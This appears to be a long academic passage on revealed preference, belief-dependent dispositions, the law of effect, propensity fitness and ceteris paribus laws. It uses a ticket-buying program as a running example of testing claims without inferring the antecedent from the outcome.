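The definitional reading does have a testable consequence if we look at several choices together. The economist Paul Samuelson used this in 1938 to rebuild the theory of consumer demand. Earlier economists had explained what people buy by the pleasure it gives them, and then, following Vilfredo Pareto and John Hicks, by an ordering of preferences. Samuelson wanted to get the same results from choices alone. Guala, in *Preferences*, describes this as the best-known application to economics of behaviourism, which tried to replace talk about mental states with talk about behaviour. He notes, though, that some historians doubt that Samuelson was ever a committed behaviourist. The name "revealed preference" dates from a 1948 article.

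Samuelson's main assumption is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a buyer takes bundle A when she could have afforded a different bundle B, then she never takes B when she could have afforded A. Let p·A be the cost of A at prices p. The axiom excludes any pair of purchases in which she takes A at prices p and B at prices q, although

p·B ≤ p·A and q·A ≤ q·B.

Suppose a buyer buys coffees and pastries for her guests. Bundle A is two coffees and four pastries, and bundle B is four coffees and two pastries. On Monday a coffee costs £1 and a pastry costs £2. On Tuesday a coffee costs £2 and a pastry costs £1.

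| | Cost of A | Cost of B | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, prices (1, 2) | 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = £10 | 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = £8 | A |
| Tuesday, prices (2, 1) | 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = £8 | 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = £10 | B |

On Monday she took A when she could have had B and kept £2, and on Tuesday she took B when she could have had A and kept £2. Together, these choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference.

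Liking the two bundles equally would not explain her purchases if she would always rather have more of either item. On Monday, she could have bought B and an extra pastry for the £10 she spent on A. If B is as good as A, then B with another pastry is better than A, so she passed over something better. We can therefore reject the claim that she was choosing the best bundle she could afford by one unchanging ranking on which more is better. The purchases don't show which part of that claim is false, since she may have changed her mind overnight or misread Monday's price list.

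But passing the test may mean very little. A buyer with no preferences might have £10 each day and divide it at random between coffee and pastries, with every division equally likely. (She can buy fractions of a pastry.) She violates the axiom only if she spends less than a third of her money on coffee on Monday, when coffee is cheap, and less than a third on pastries on Tuesday, when pastries are cheap. The chance of that is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, so she passes about 89% of the time. If prices stayed the same on Tuesday and she had £20 to spend that day, she would always pass, because she couldn't have afforded any of Tuesday's bundles on Monday.

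Consistent choices also don't show what a system prefers, if preferring means more than choosing. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine a person who systematically chooses whatever will make him least happy. His choices fit a ranking perfectly, but that ranking is the reverse of his own. Similarly, if a programmer reversed the ticket program's list by mistake, the program would always buy the ticket it ranked last, and its purchases could still be consistent. Someone who saw only the purchases would conclude that the program preferred slow, expensive trains, but reading the ranking as well would reveal the mistake.

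We can test for patterns other than a single ranking. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who first crosses out any hotel if another on the list has more stars and a lower price, then uses a more complicated rule to choose from the rest. Suppose he would choose the Court over the Alpine if those were the only two. The Bay is then added to the list, with more stars than the Court and a lower price, so he crosses out the Court. He prefers the Alpine to the Bay, so he books the Alpine. Adding a hotel that he doesn't choose has changed his choice between the other two, which no single ranking of the three could explain. But his method still implies that he will never book the Court when the Bay is on the list, so one such booking would refute the claim that he chooses this way.

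### Describing the options more finely

Perhaps the café buyer likes to treat her guests to whatever costs most that day. Then four pastries on Monday, when pastries are expensive, are not the same to her as four pastries on Tuesday. We could say that there were really four options. On Monday she chose between A with expensive pastries and B with expensive pastries, and on Tuesday between A with expensive coffee and B with expensive coffee. She never faced the same two options twice, so she did not violate the axiom.

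We can do this with any record of choices, because no two occasions are exactly alike. If we include the date in the description of every option, nobody can violate the weak axiom. The definitional reading then makes no claim that could be refuted, since the axiom was the only one.

Forbidding all such redescriptions would be wrong, though. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen describes a polite guest who takes nothing when only one apple is left in the basket, but who would take that apple if there were another beside it. He looks inconsistent if we describe his options as "an apple" and "nothing", because adding an apple he doesn't take changes his choice between the first apple and nothing. The apparent inconsistency disappears if we describe one option as "taking the last apple". Sen argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without knowing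 something about what the person is trying to do.

The philosopher John Broome argues in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we must rule out some descriptions. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, staying home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him, and mountaineering to staying home because he thinks staying home would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular. Maurice answers that staying home after turning down a mountaineering trip is different from staying home after turning down Rome, because only the first is cowardly. If these count as two separate options, he can rank all four without a circle. He most prefers staying home instead of visiting Rome, followed by visiting Rome, then mountaineering, then staying home instead of mountaineering.

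If Maurice can always reply like this, requiring his preferences to be consistent rules nothing out. Broome therefore proposes counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may be a good enough reason to separate the two ways of staying at home. The day of the week usually isn't, so the café buyer can't defend her purchases by pointing out that one was on a Monday. Broome concludes that someone who thinks rationality requires only consistency, and otherwise leaves people free to prefer anything they like, can't say what consistency requires without first saying which differences it is reasonable to care about.

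Broome's rule is less useful for predicting what people will do, because people care about things that they have no good reason to care about. A gambler may insist on the seat with his lucky number, and we would predict his choices badly if we described all the seats as the same. For prediction, we only need to settle how we describe the options before the person next chooses, and then use that description to predict the choice. If the café buyer really wants to treat her guests to whatever costs most, she should buy mostly coffee the next time coffee is expensive, but not when she eats alone. This prediction could be wrong, so it can be tested, but it relies on a view about why she chooses, and Samuelson wanted to do without such views.

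An observer can also go wrong by describing the options differently from how the chooser sees them. In another example from Rubinstein and Salant, someone receives the files of two candidates, piled in alphabetical order. He never reads the files and always takes the top one, so he picks candidate A. An observer concludes that he prefers A to B, but he would have picked B if B's file had been on top.

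### Motives, beliefs and outcomes

Sen had attacked the link between preference and choice earlier, in *Rational Fools* (1977). In his story, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which he would have chosen. The first says the smaller one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. The first boy never made this choice, but suppose he was right about what he would have done. On the definitional reading, he preferred the small apple and got what he preferred. Sen thinks he might have chosen it from commitment, meaning a principle such as good manners, even though he would have been better off with the large one. We can't tell from a choice, actual or hypothetical, whether he would have been better off with the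 small apple or was acting from commitment.

Hausman agrees with Sen that we shouldn't define preference as choice, but he thinks Sen puts too much weight on the idea that to prefer something is to be better off with it. For example, Abigail may prefer that the Republicans win back the Senate even though she knows it won't affect her own interests. In Hausman's view, good manners help determine what the boy prefers overall.

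His main argument against the definitional reading is that choice depends on belief. Guala gives an example. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he thinks Vesuvio is closed, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli, thinks both are open, and also goes there. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences. Samuelson avoided this problem by assuming that consumers know everything relevant about the goods they buy. Without that assumption, we can infer Tony's preference from where he eats only if we know his beliefs, and we can infer his beliefs only if we know his preference.

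Tony's belief also affects what he would do on another night. If we inferred from tonight's dinner that he prefers Bella Napoli, we would wrongly predict that he would still go there after learning that Vesuvio was open, when in fact he would go to Vesuvio.

Hausman's second argument concerns outcomes that nobody can choose. In a game, what a player should do often depends on how she ranks the results of another player's moves. Rubinstein and Salant give a simple case in which two people each choose a or b without knowing the other's choice. Both want to match, and both prefer matching on a to matching on b. The first player chooses a if the other is going to choose a, and b if the other is going to choose b. Her choices show that she would rather match than not, but they never show that she prefers matching on a, because she doesn't control what the other player does. Similarly, voters have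 preferences about who wins an election, though no single voter chooses the winner.

A defender of the definitional reading could say that the player would pick matching on a if she could decide for both players. She probably would, but this is a claim about a choice outside the game, and we would need a reason to believe it.

Hausman's own account nearly runs into the difficulty he finds in the definitional reading. He says that a preference is *total*, meaning that everything except beliefs and constraints affects a choice by affecting the preference. If Anna knew that both trains had places and booked the express, it seems to follow that she preferred the express, all things considered. To avoid this, Hausman links a person's preferences among actions to her preferences among their consequences and her beliefs about how likely those consequences are. If Anna's other decisions show that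 she cares most about arriving rested, and she thinks the sleeper is the best way to do that, we can predict that she will book the sleeper, and we can find out if we were wrong. For the same reason, a voter's past choice between P and Q helps us predict her choice between R and S only as far as it is evidence of which policies and personalities she likes.

### States of mind and dispositions

Even if choices are the best evidence of preferences, preferences may be something other than choices. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, think that many economists confuse the evidence for preferences with the preferences themselves. An archaeologist's evidence consists of pots and other objects, but her theories are about how people lived. Similarly, an economist might use only choices as evidence for a theory about people's minds.

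Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real mental states, by comparing economics with other sciences. Physicists accept that electrons exist, though nobody can observe them directly, because their best theories can't be true without them. Economists' best theories of decision-making refer to preferences and beliefs, so economists should accept that these exist too, unless they have special reasons to doubt the theories. Dietrich and List also take a functionalist view of preferences, in which anything that directs an agent's actions in the right way counts as a preference, whatever it is made of.

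The argument depends on taking the theories at face value. Clarke, in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, points out that scientists often use a model without believing everything it seems to imply. A physicist who models a ball on a frictionless slope believes only that the friction is too small to matter. An economist could likewise use a model with preferences in it and believe only what it implies about choices. Dietrich and List would answer that a model can simplify something that exists, as a model of a planet does. This is true, but it doesn't settle whether preferences exist, as the planet does, or are only a useful assumption, like the frictionless slope.

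If mentalism is right, someone can have a preference between two things that nobody will ever offer her. Rubinstein and Salant mention preferences about what to do if one became emperor of Rome. Someone who has thought about this may have a definite preference, which we might learn by asking her. But Dietrich and List also accept that several theories can fit all the evidence, and that sometimes there is no fact about which is right. For example, economists measure preferences under uncertainty on a scale with no fixed zero or unit, so most of them think it is meaningless to ask whether someone likes one outcome exactly twice as much as another.

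Guala thinks preferences are dispositions that depend on belief. For example, Tony is disposed to eat at Vesuvio when he believes it is open. This explains why Tony and Vincent can make the same choice from different preferences, so Guala rejects behaviourism. He also rejects mentalism as a general account, because very different mechanisms can produce the same disposition. Suppose Tony once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time, he felt sick at the thought of it; the second time, he remembered the illness and decided against it; and by the third, he was refusing out of habit. It is useful to say that he prefers not to eat it, even though the mechanism was different each time.

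The mechanism need not be in anyone's head. Guala describes a hiring committee whose three members rank the candidates as follows:

- Smith, Jones, Brown
- Brown, Smith, Jones
- Jones, Brown, Smith

If the members vote on two candidates at a time, Smith beats Jones by two votes to one, Jones beats Brown by two to one, and Brown beats Smith by two to one. The committee's preferences are circular, though no member's are. The voting rule causes this, and we wouldn't find that out by studying the members' psychology. Guala also applies the theory of choice to crabs and robots, and on his view there is nothing odd about ascribing preferences to a ticket program.

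The committee shows how we can wrongly predict a choice that nobody has offered. Suppose it had voted only twice, choosing Smith over Jones and Jones over Brown. We might infer that it would choose Smith over Brown, which would be a reasonable inference about most people but is false of this committee. We could work that out before a third vote from the members' rankings and the voting rule. On Guala's account, a preference can exist without the occasion that would reveal it, but we can predict the choice better when we know more about what produces the preference.

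### Defending revealed preference

Vredenburgh agrees that revealed preferences are dispositions to behave, and argues that such dispositions can explain behaviour. Her example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated housing. Two groups, which she calls dogs and cats, live on a grid. Each animal moves if the share of its own kind in the neighbouring cells is below its threshold. If a dog's threshold is 40% and all eight neighbouring cells are occupied, it moves if three of its neighbours are dogs (37.5%) but stays if four are (50%).

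If the groups are about the same size and every animal has the same threshold, the model produces a random pattern when the threshold is below one third and a segregated one when it is above. Changing the threshold changes the pattern. On a theory that explains causes in terms of what would have happened otherwise, this makes the thresholds a cause of the segregation, even if we don't know why a dog moves when it does.

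This is a good answer to the claim that dispositions never explain anything, because the modeller sets the thresholds before running the model and the segregated pattern is more than any one animal's move. Saying that dogs like this one move in such conditions is a much less informative explanation of why a particular dog moved. We can use the threshold to work out what the dog would do in conditions it never meets, but only because the modeller made it a rule. For a real resident who has never lived among strangers, we would need evidence that she has such a threshold and that it would stay the same if her neighbours changed.

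Clarke defends the view that, in economic models, statements about preferences are shorthand for statements about choices, including choices in circumstances that never arise. "Eve prefers lobster to steak" describes what she would choose if a menu had both, even if no menu ever does. He leaves out far-fetched circumstances, which he defines as those in which her ordinary preferences would be different. This excludes cases in which being offered lobster changes what she likes, much as Lewis excluded cases in which striking a glass changes its structure. Clarke acknowledges that his definition of preference therefore relies on the idea of preference.

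With the shorthand, a model can predict choices correctly even if it misdescribes the mind behind them. Clarke imagines a man, Adam, who compulsively buys kitchenware he doesn't want, when he would rather rent films. An economist who assigns him a strong preference for kitchenware may predict his spending well. She has misdescribed his mind, but that doesn't matter if she only wants to know how a tax on saucepans would affect his purchases. It would matter if she wanted to know what would make him happier, or what he would buy if a doctor cured his compulsion.

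Clarke also shows how we could get evidence about choices that nobody has offered. Suppose researchers spend a year offering twenty people different combinations of Coke and Pepsi, and find that each person chooses whichever option has the higher value of

a ln(x) + (1 − a) ln(y),

where x is the number of cans of Coke, y is the number of cans of Pepsi, and a is a number that differs from person to person. For Conor, a is 2/3, so he chooses the option with the higher value of x²y. He would take four Cokes and one Pepsi (16) over two Cokes and three Pepsis (12). Rose's a is 1/4, so she goes by xy³ and would take the second option, which scores 54 against 4. These are predictions about Conor and Rose even if the researchers never offered them that pair.

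The researchers then discover that the electrical response of a person's skin while drinking Coke is a good guide to *a*. They measure this response in a thousand other people and use it to estimate what each would choose, without offering them a choice. The model is only about choices, but some of the evidence for it now comes from skin measurements. The estimates depend on the twenty people's actual choices, which connect the skin response to *a*, and on the assumption that the same connection holds for everybody else.

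Johanna Thoma, who defends revealed preference in two papers from 2021, tries to answer the objection about belief. According to Hausman, she proposes describing Tony as choosing only among the restaurants he thinks are open. Vesuvio is then not one of his options, so his choice doesn't reveal whether he prefers it. She sees an advantage in leaving open what goes on inside people when they choose, since economists often don't know and may not need to.

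Hausman replies that we can then no longer see what Tony and Vincent chose by watching where they eat. Both went to Bella Napoli, but Vincent could have gone to Vesuvio, while Tony thought it was closed. To describe their options correctly, we have to find out what they believe, and Hausman argues that this requires assumptions about what they want. Even if Tony tells us that he thinks Vesuvio is closed, we have to assume that he wants to tell the truth. Thoma could answer that economists may take beliefs as given and leave it to others to discover them. But we would still have to decide which of Tony's many beliefs belong in the description. He may believe that Vesuvio has green chairs, and we leave this out because he doesn't care about chairs. So we seem to be using what we know about his preferences to describe the choices that were supposed to reveal them.

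Thoma also objects to mentalism. Someone may drink coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she wants to stay calm for a meeting. To treat her as consistent, we have to describe the options as "coffee with no meeting", "tea before a meeting" and so on, and Thoma doubts that people have mental preferences between such detailed options. Hausman answers that people's choices are no more detailed. We see only coffee one day and tea the next, and we may be surprised on the third day when she has a sore throat and takes tea again. On either view, we add as much detail as we need for a particular prediction and accept that we may have missed something.

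They disagree most about options that someone has never faced. Hausman says that he has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. If preferring toast means having chosen it when those were the only two options, then he doesn't prefer toast. If it means never having chosen bran flakes when both were available, then he does prefer toast, but by the same argument he also prefers bran flakes. This is again the problem with the material conditional, under which a stone that never goes near water counts as soluble.

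Thoma can avoid both results by saying that Hausman prefers toast if he *would* choose it. Hausman points out that a hypothetical choice is a prediction, not a choice, and that to make the prediction we must say he is now disposed to choose toast if he comes to believe that he can have either. He thinks that such a belief-dependent disposition is already a mental preference. That may be right about people, though he accepts Guala's point that committees and robots can have belief-dependent dispositions with a different basis. In the ticket program, for instance, a stored list of available tickets functions as a belief, and an engineer can read it. We can't read off Hausman's choice of breakfast in this way, so to say that he would take the toast, we need other evidence, such as what he has chosen from similar breakfasts or what he says when we ask him.

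## Identifying the antecedent without looking at the outcome

An engineer who reads the ticket program's stored ranking before the program buys anything can tell whether the sleeper is first without knowing whether the program will buy it. This is independent identification of the antecedent, which means establishing that the antecedent holds in a case without relying on whether the consequent occurred in that case.

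Let us call whatever she reads, such as the top line of the ranking file, the sign of the antecedent. For a fair test, the sign has to meet four requirements:

1. People can read it without knowing the outcome of the same case.
2. They choose the sign, and read it, before they know that outcome.
3. It can occur when the consequent fails.
4. They have separate evidence that it tracks the antecedent, meaning that it is present when the antecedent holds and absent when it doesn't.

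### What goes wrong without them

Suppose the program's status page has a "preferred ticket" field, which it copies from the receipt. The field matches the purchase in all 300 cases, but it would also have matched if the program had bought tickets at random. Treating the match as evidence of a preference is the same mistake as concluding that an AI model was not trying only because it failed. The rule against using outcomes applies only to the case we are testing, though. Purchases on other nights may be good evidence of what the program will rank first tonight.

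Timing matters because an observer who already knows the outcome can choose a sign to fit it. Suppose there are five tickets for each journey, and each of three old log files lists one of the five at random. If the observer picks a file in advance, it lists the purchased ticket one time in five. If she waits for the purchase and then looks for a file that matches it, she finds one about 49% of the time (1 − (4/5)³). She can still do her reading after the purchase, using last year's rankings, if she chooses the file and writes down the top entry before she looks at the receipts.

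Some signs of the antecedent are easy to read before looking at the outcome but are missing when the consequent fails. If the program deleted its ranking whenever it ended a session without buying anything, an engineer could read every surviving ranking without looking at the receipt and still never find a session without a purchase. The 300 recorded purchases have a similar gap. They could include cases where the program bought a lower-ranked ticket, but not cases where it ranked a ticket first and then bought nothing, because only purchases were recorded. To look for that failure, the engineers need a list of every journey for which the program ranked tickets.

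Finally, a sign may have nothing to do with the antecedent. The colour of the traveller's suitcase is easy to check beforehand, but we have no reason to think that a red suitcase means the program ranks the sleeper first. More realistically, the program might keep one ranking for display and buy from another. Engineers who read the display copy might then wrongly conclude that the program doesn't buy what it ranks first. They can guard against this without making a purchase, either by reading the code that writes the file or by giving price more weight and seeing whether cheap tickets move up. Milgram's questionnaires, which people filled in afterwards, may not show whether the antecedent held.

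Even a good sign is sometimes wrong. Suppose the program always buys what it ranks first, and the sign shows the sleeper in first place in 100 sessions, 10 of them by mistake. In those 10 sessions the program buys something else, which looks to the engineers like an exception to the rule even though the program followed it. They need to know the sign's error rate before they reject a rule because of a few failures.

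The stored ranking can meet all four requirements. Rats and moths have no such file, and critics have accused psychologists and biologists of inferring the antecedent from the outcome.

### Rewards and learning

According to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, an animal becomes more likely to repeat an act if the result is satisfying. Thorndike counted a result as satisfying if the animal does nothing to avoid it and often tries to get it or keep it. Leo Postman, reviewing the law's history, complained that researchers can usually find out what satisfies an animal only by seeing what it learns. They can't then cite that satisfaction as the cause of the learning.

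Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, answers by imagining a Martian who has never felt hunger or pleasure. The Martian watches a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after many runs it nearly always turns right. The Martian lists what happens only after a right turn. The rat twists its body to the right, approaches a green wall, enters a box with knots in the wood, gets nearer to the North Pole and to a dynamo across the campus, and finds sunflower seeds. He varies these one at a time. Only the seeds make a difference, and they work best when the rat has not eaten for a while.

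So far, the Martian knows only that seeds strengthen right turns in this maze. He then discovers that they also strengthen pressing levers, pulling chains and rolling marbles. Meehl defines a reinforcer as something that strengthens at least one learnable response, and a learnable response as one that any sort of experience can strengthen. His Weak Law of Effect is that a reinforcer will strengthen every learnable response. To refute it, a researcher would have to find something that strengthens one response but cannot strengthen another that the animal is already known to be able to learn.

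This meets the requirements. The sign is the seeds' effect in the maze, and the outcome is their effect on lever-pressing. An experimenter can finish the maze runs before she builds the lever, and the seeds may then fail to increase lever-pressing. She can check that the seeds caused the change in behavior in the maze by removing them and putting them back. But the maze runs don't test the law, because she has used them to identify the reinforcer.

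The law is most at risk of becoming empty when it fails. Meehl thinks it would be nearly impossible to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room and leave it in a box in return for food, though cats can learn to carry things. He lets researchers explain such failures by a stronger opposing response, much as physicists use balanced forces to explain why a system doesn't move. This explanation is justified if we can establish separately that hungry cats eat liver when they get hold of it, but not if our only evidence of an opposing response is that the cat failed to learn.

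Meehl also describes a Strong Law of Effect, according to which all learning involves a reinforcer that works across situations. On his account, saying that a rat learned because of a reward makes two claims, either of which could be false: that the rat received something known to strengthen responses in its species, and that it would not have learned otherwise. A defender of the law therefore can't call just any change a reinforcer, even though something always changes when an animal acts.

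But he admits that the Strong Law is hard to refute as it stands. In an experiment by Hugh Blodgett, rats that had explored a maze without food made far fewer errors once there was food at the end, which suggests that they had already learned the route. A defender can reply that the big improvement did follow a reward. This reply is consistent with the law, which doesn't specify how large a reward has to be or how quickly it has to work.

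A different way of identifying rewards later caused problems for the Weak Law. David Premack (1959), in *Towards Empirical Behavior Laws*, proposed measuring how often an animal does various things when nothing depends on them. Suppose it does A most often, then B, then C. Premack predicted that A would reinforce B and C, B would reinforce only C, and C would reinforce neither. Eisenberger and colleagues (1967) report that a monkey's handling of objects fitted this pattern. They also describe rats for which running or drinking, whichever was more probable, reinforced the other.

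If B reinforces C but not A, and something else can strengthen A, then the Weak Law is false. That would still support Meehl's defence of the law against the charge of circularity, because a circular law could not have conflicted with a result like Premack's.

Premack's rule needed changing too. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan (1991), in *Reinforcement in Applied Settings*, trace the improvements from Meehl through Premack to an approach based on response deprivation, in which an activity can reward another if the conditions for earning it keep it below its usual level. For example, suppose a child left to herself draws for 30 minutes and reads for 10. By Premack's rule, reading can't reward drawing, because she does less of it. But if she has to draw for an hour to earn each 10 minutes of reading, her usual 30 minutes of drawing would earn her only 5 minutes of reading. The later approach therefore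 predicts that she will draw more than usual. Researchers can make both predictions by timing her before they set any conditions.

### Fitness

The phrase "survival of the fittest" has attracted the same objection. If biologists call an organism fit because it left many offspring, they can't use its fitness to explain why it left so many. In *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (1979), the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty replied that fitness is a propensity, a disposition that comes in degrees of probability. They measure an organism's fitness in an environment by its expected number of offspring,

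0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + ...,

where P(n) is the probability that it leaves n offspring there.

In one example, identical twins are standing together in a forest when lightning kills one of them. The other goes on to have offspring. If fitness were actual reproductive success, the survivor would be much fitter. On the propensity view, the twins were equally fit and one was unlucky.

Suppose a dark moth has a 50% chance of leaving no offspring, a 30% chance of leaving two and a 20% chance of leaving seven. Its fitness is 0.6 + 1.4 = 2. For a pale moth in the same wood, the chances are 60%, 30% and 10%, so its fitness is 1.3. If we compare one moth of each kind, the pale one still leaves more offspring 23% of the time. If we compare a hundred of each, and each moth's outcome is independent of the others, the chance that the pale moths leave more in total is only about 2%.

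So an organism can be fitter than another and still leave fewer offspring, as the third requirement demands. But calling fitness a propensity doesn't tell us how to measure a moth's fitness. A biologist who estimates the fitness of this year's moths by counting their offspring, and then uses the estimate to explain the count, is like someone reading the program's status page. Mills and Beatty point to the physical traits the propensity depends on. For example, a biologist can check whether birds find it harder to see dark moths on sooty tree trunks. She could also count the offspring of similar moths in similar woods, as Meehl's experimenter uses the maze to predict what will happen with the lever.

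The slogan itself still has little content, because probability theory alone implies that, in a large enough population, types with more expected offspring will very probably leave more. A biologist learns more from a particular claim, such as that dark moths are fitter than pale ones in sooty woods, because that claim could be false.

### Whether wanting can cause acting

In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers argued that a desire can't cause the action it is a desire for. A. I. Melden gave a well-known version of this "logical connection" argument in *Free Action* (1961). It starts from David Hume's idea that a cause and its effect must be distinct, so that one could occur without the other. But we can't say what the desire to raise one's arm is without mentioning raising one's arm. And if a woman could easily raise her arm, knew of no reason not to and never did, we would doubt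 that she had wanted to. The conclusion is that wanting and acting are connected by what the words mean, and therefore not as cause and effect.

Donald Davidson replied in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that causation connects events, whereas logical connections hold between descriptions of events. Suppose a spark caused a fire. If we describe the spark as "the cause of the fire", then "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true because of what the words mean, but the spark still caused the fire. In the same way, a desire can cause an action even if we describe the desire by mentioning the action.

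Davidson's reply defeats the argument about causation, but it doesn't give us a way to test whether a particular desire leads to a particular action. If all we know about the spark is that it caused the fire, we can't use that to predict a fire. We need another description, such as "a spark that landed on dry straw". Davidson makes a similar point about solubility. We learn something when we hear that a lump dissolved because it was soluble, but we would learn more from a description of its crystal structure, and we could discover how that structure is connected with dissolving only by experiment. In a test of the ticket program, we can use the description "the sleeper's number is on the top line of the ranking file", but not "the state that leads it to buy the sleeper".

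Melden's side is right that we would eventually stop saying someone wanted a thing if she never did anything about it. The claim can still be tested in a single case, because even if the meaning of "want" requires that people usually act on what they want, a person can want something and fail to act on it on a particular occasion.

### Other things being equal

Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, discuss the generalisation that if a person wants something, she will take steps to get it. Kistler (2020), in *Laws, Exceptions and Dispositions*, offers himself as an exception, because he wants to be lying on a beach but is writing instead. The usual remedy is to add "other things being equal" (*ceteris paribus*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* notes that generalisations with exceptions still help people explain and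 predict events, and support counterfactuals. But if every exception counts as interference, the hedged claim is true whatever people do.

Marc Lange (2002) thinks a hedge such as "other things being equal" has a definite meaning when the people who use it share an understanding of what counts as a disturbance. Physicists who say that a metal bar expands when heated, other things being equal, can't list everything that might prevent this, but they know that someone hammering on both ends of the bar would count. Earman and Roberts want scientists to be able to say, before a test, what a law rules out. They worry that the members of a scientific community could agree with one another and still change what they count as interference whenever a result didn't fit the law, as critics have accused psychoanalysts of doing.

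Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a different safeguard in 1995. They don't require a list of possible interferences. As Earman and Roberts explain the condition, "other things being equal, if something is F, then it is G" has content and is true if, whenever something is F but not G, an independent factor explains why. The factor is independent if it also explains something else, which neither follows logically from the failure nor depends on it causally. (F and G must also be suitable properties for a law, which excludes Goodman's "grue", and there must be at least one actual F.)

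For example, Anna's tiredness would be a proper excuse for booking the express if it also explained why she fell asleep at eight that evening. If a friend says only that something must have put her off, this "something" explains nothing except the booking, so it doesn't count as an excuse.

Earman and Roberts object that the condition counts absurd claims as laws. One example is the claim that, other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity. A glass marble is spherical and doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains some of its behaviour when heated. The same is true of any other sphere that doesn't conduct. The claim therefore meets the condition, even though being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity, because the condition doesn't require F to be relevant to G. They doubt that anyone can add this requirement without relying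 on the idea of a law, which the condition was meant to explain.

They are right that the condition is not enough to make something a law. But we can often test directly whether a generalisation's antecedent is relevant. A copper cube conducts just as well after we melt it and cast it as a ball, and glass conducts in neither shape. Engineers can likewise move the sleeper up and down the ranking and see whether purchases change. Such experiments can reveal that an antecedent makes no difference, though they can't establish what a law is.

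Kistler objects instead that each interfering factor works through its own laws, many of which also need hedges, so Pietroski and Rey end up including much of science in the meaning of a single law. He thinks they mistook a method for telling exceptions from refutations for an account of what laws mean. We can still use the condition as a method. It works best if we decide in advance what will count as interference, because so many things are true of Anna's evening that a friend who looks for an explanation after the booking will usually find a real fact that seems to provide one.

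### Hedged laws as claims about dispositions

Lipton (1999), in *All Else Being Equal*, argues that some hedged laws describe stable dispositions. On his reading, "glass breaks when dropped, other things being equal" means that glass is fragile and doesn't easily lose its fragility. This is true even of a glass in protective packing. Similarly, the law that planets move in ellipses, other things being equal, describes a force that is always acting. No planet moves in an exact ellipse, because the other planets pull on it too. But we can say how strong gravity is without knowing what other forces there are, so the claim isn't empty.

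Lipton accepts that we can't infer from a hedged law alone what would have happened in a particular case. Two playing cards leaned against each other will stand up, other things being equal. It doesn't follow that a particular pair would have stood if someone had leaned them together, since it might have been windy. This is why the argument about the sleeper needed a separate line about last night's card and form.

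Lipton calls one objection to his own view the Humean's revenge. We seem to have to explain "fragile" by saying that a fragile thing would break if dropped, other things being equal, which brings back the hedge. He replies that "fragile" may get its meaning as words for natural kinds do, from typical examples, theory and the way the world is actually divided into kinds. If so, people can talk about fragility without being able to list the conditions in which fragile things break. Kistler, who also favours dispositions, adds that finding out what interferes in a given case is a job for science, and that we shouldn't reject a philosophical account for failing to do it.

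These replies may explain how we can mean something by "fragile". To test whether a particular glass is fragile, we still need a sign other than breaking, so that we can distinguish a glass whose fragility didn't show from one that was never fragile. We also have to limit the conditions in which the disposition is supposed to show itself. Kowalenko (2003), in *The Goodman-Kripke Paradox*, points out that any claim about a disposition is true under the right ideal conditions. For instance, the ticket program would buy a ticket to the wrong city every time if the ideal conditions included an engineer rewriting its code to do so.

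### A refused payment

Suppose the ranking file showed the sleeper in first place at 21:00, the program sent an order at 21:02, and the bank refused the payment, so the traveller got no ticket.

Suppose a program ranks a ticket first and orders it, but the purchase fails. The claim "Whenever the program ranks a ticket first, it buys that ticket" is then false. If the card had expired, a version of the claim that applies only when the program has a valid card is unaffected, because this case doesn't meet its antecedent. The claim "Whenever the program ranks a ticket first, it orders that ticket" has passed a test.

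The hedged version, "other things being equal, the program buys what it ranks first", is not refuted if the refusal counts as interference. An expired card justifies counting it that way, because the engineers can read the expiry date without knowing what happened to the order, and the same date might explain why a hotel refused the card that afternoon. The expired card therefore satisfies Pietroski and Rey's condition.

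But suppose the card was valid, and the program has a bug that makes it send the bank the wrong amount whenever an order includes a berth. The bug also explains some strange figures in an expenses report that the program wrote before sending the order. Because it explains something besides the missing ticket, the bug too counts as interference by Pietroski and Rey's condition. Yet it would be misleading to say that the program was ready to buy the sleeper and something stopped it, because the fault is in the routine we wanted to test, the one that is supposed to turn a ranking into a purchase. Their condition doesn't distinguish an obstacle outside that routine from a defect in it.

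The engineers can tell whether the cause is an expired card or the bug by ordering a day ticket with the same card. An expired card would stop that order too, but the bug would not. They can also replace the card and let the program order the sleeper again. If the payment goes through, the old card was the problem. If the bank refuses it again but accepts the day ticket, they should look for a fault in how the program orders berths.

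The hedged claim may predict outcomes poorly even if every exception is justified. Suppose the program orders the top-ranked ticket for each of the next 50 journeys, and the bank refuses 40 of the payments because of problems with the card. The program may well be disposed to buy what it ranks first, but anyone who used this to predict that the traveller would get a ticket would be wrong 80% of the time. Reporting that the program ordered its top-ranked ticket all 50 times, and that 10 of those orders produced a ticket, would be more useful. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) suggest that scientists who write "ceteris paribus" are only pointing to more respectable claims, and these two figures are claims of that kind.

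## What an AI model could do if it tried

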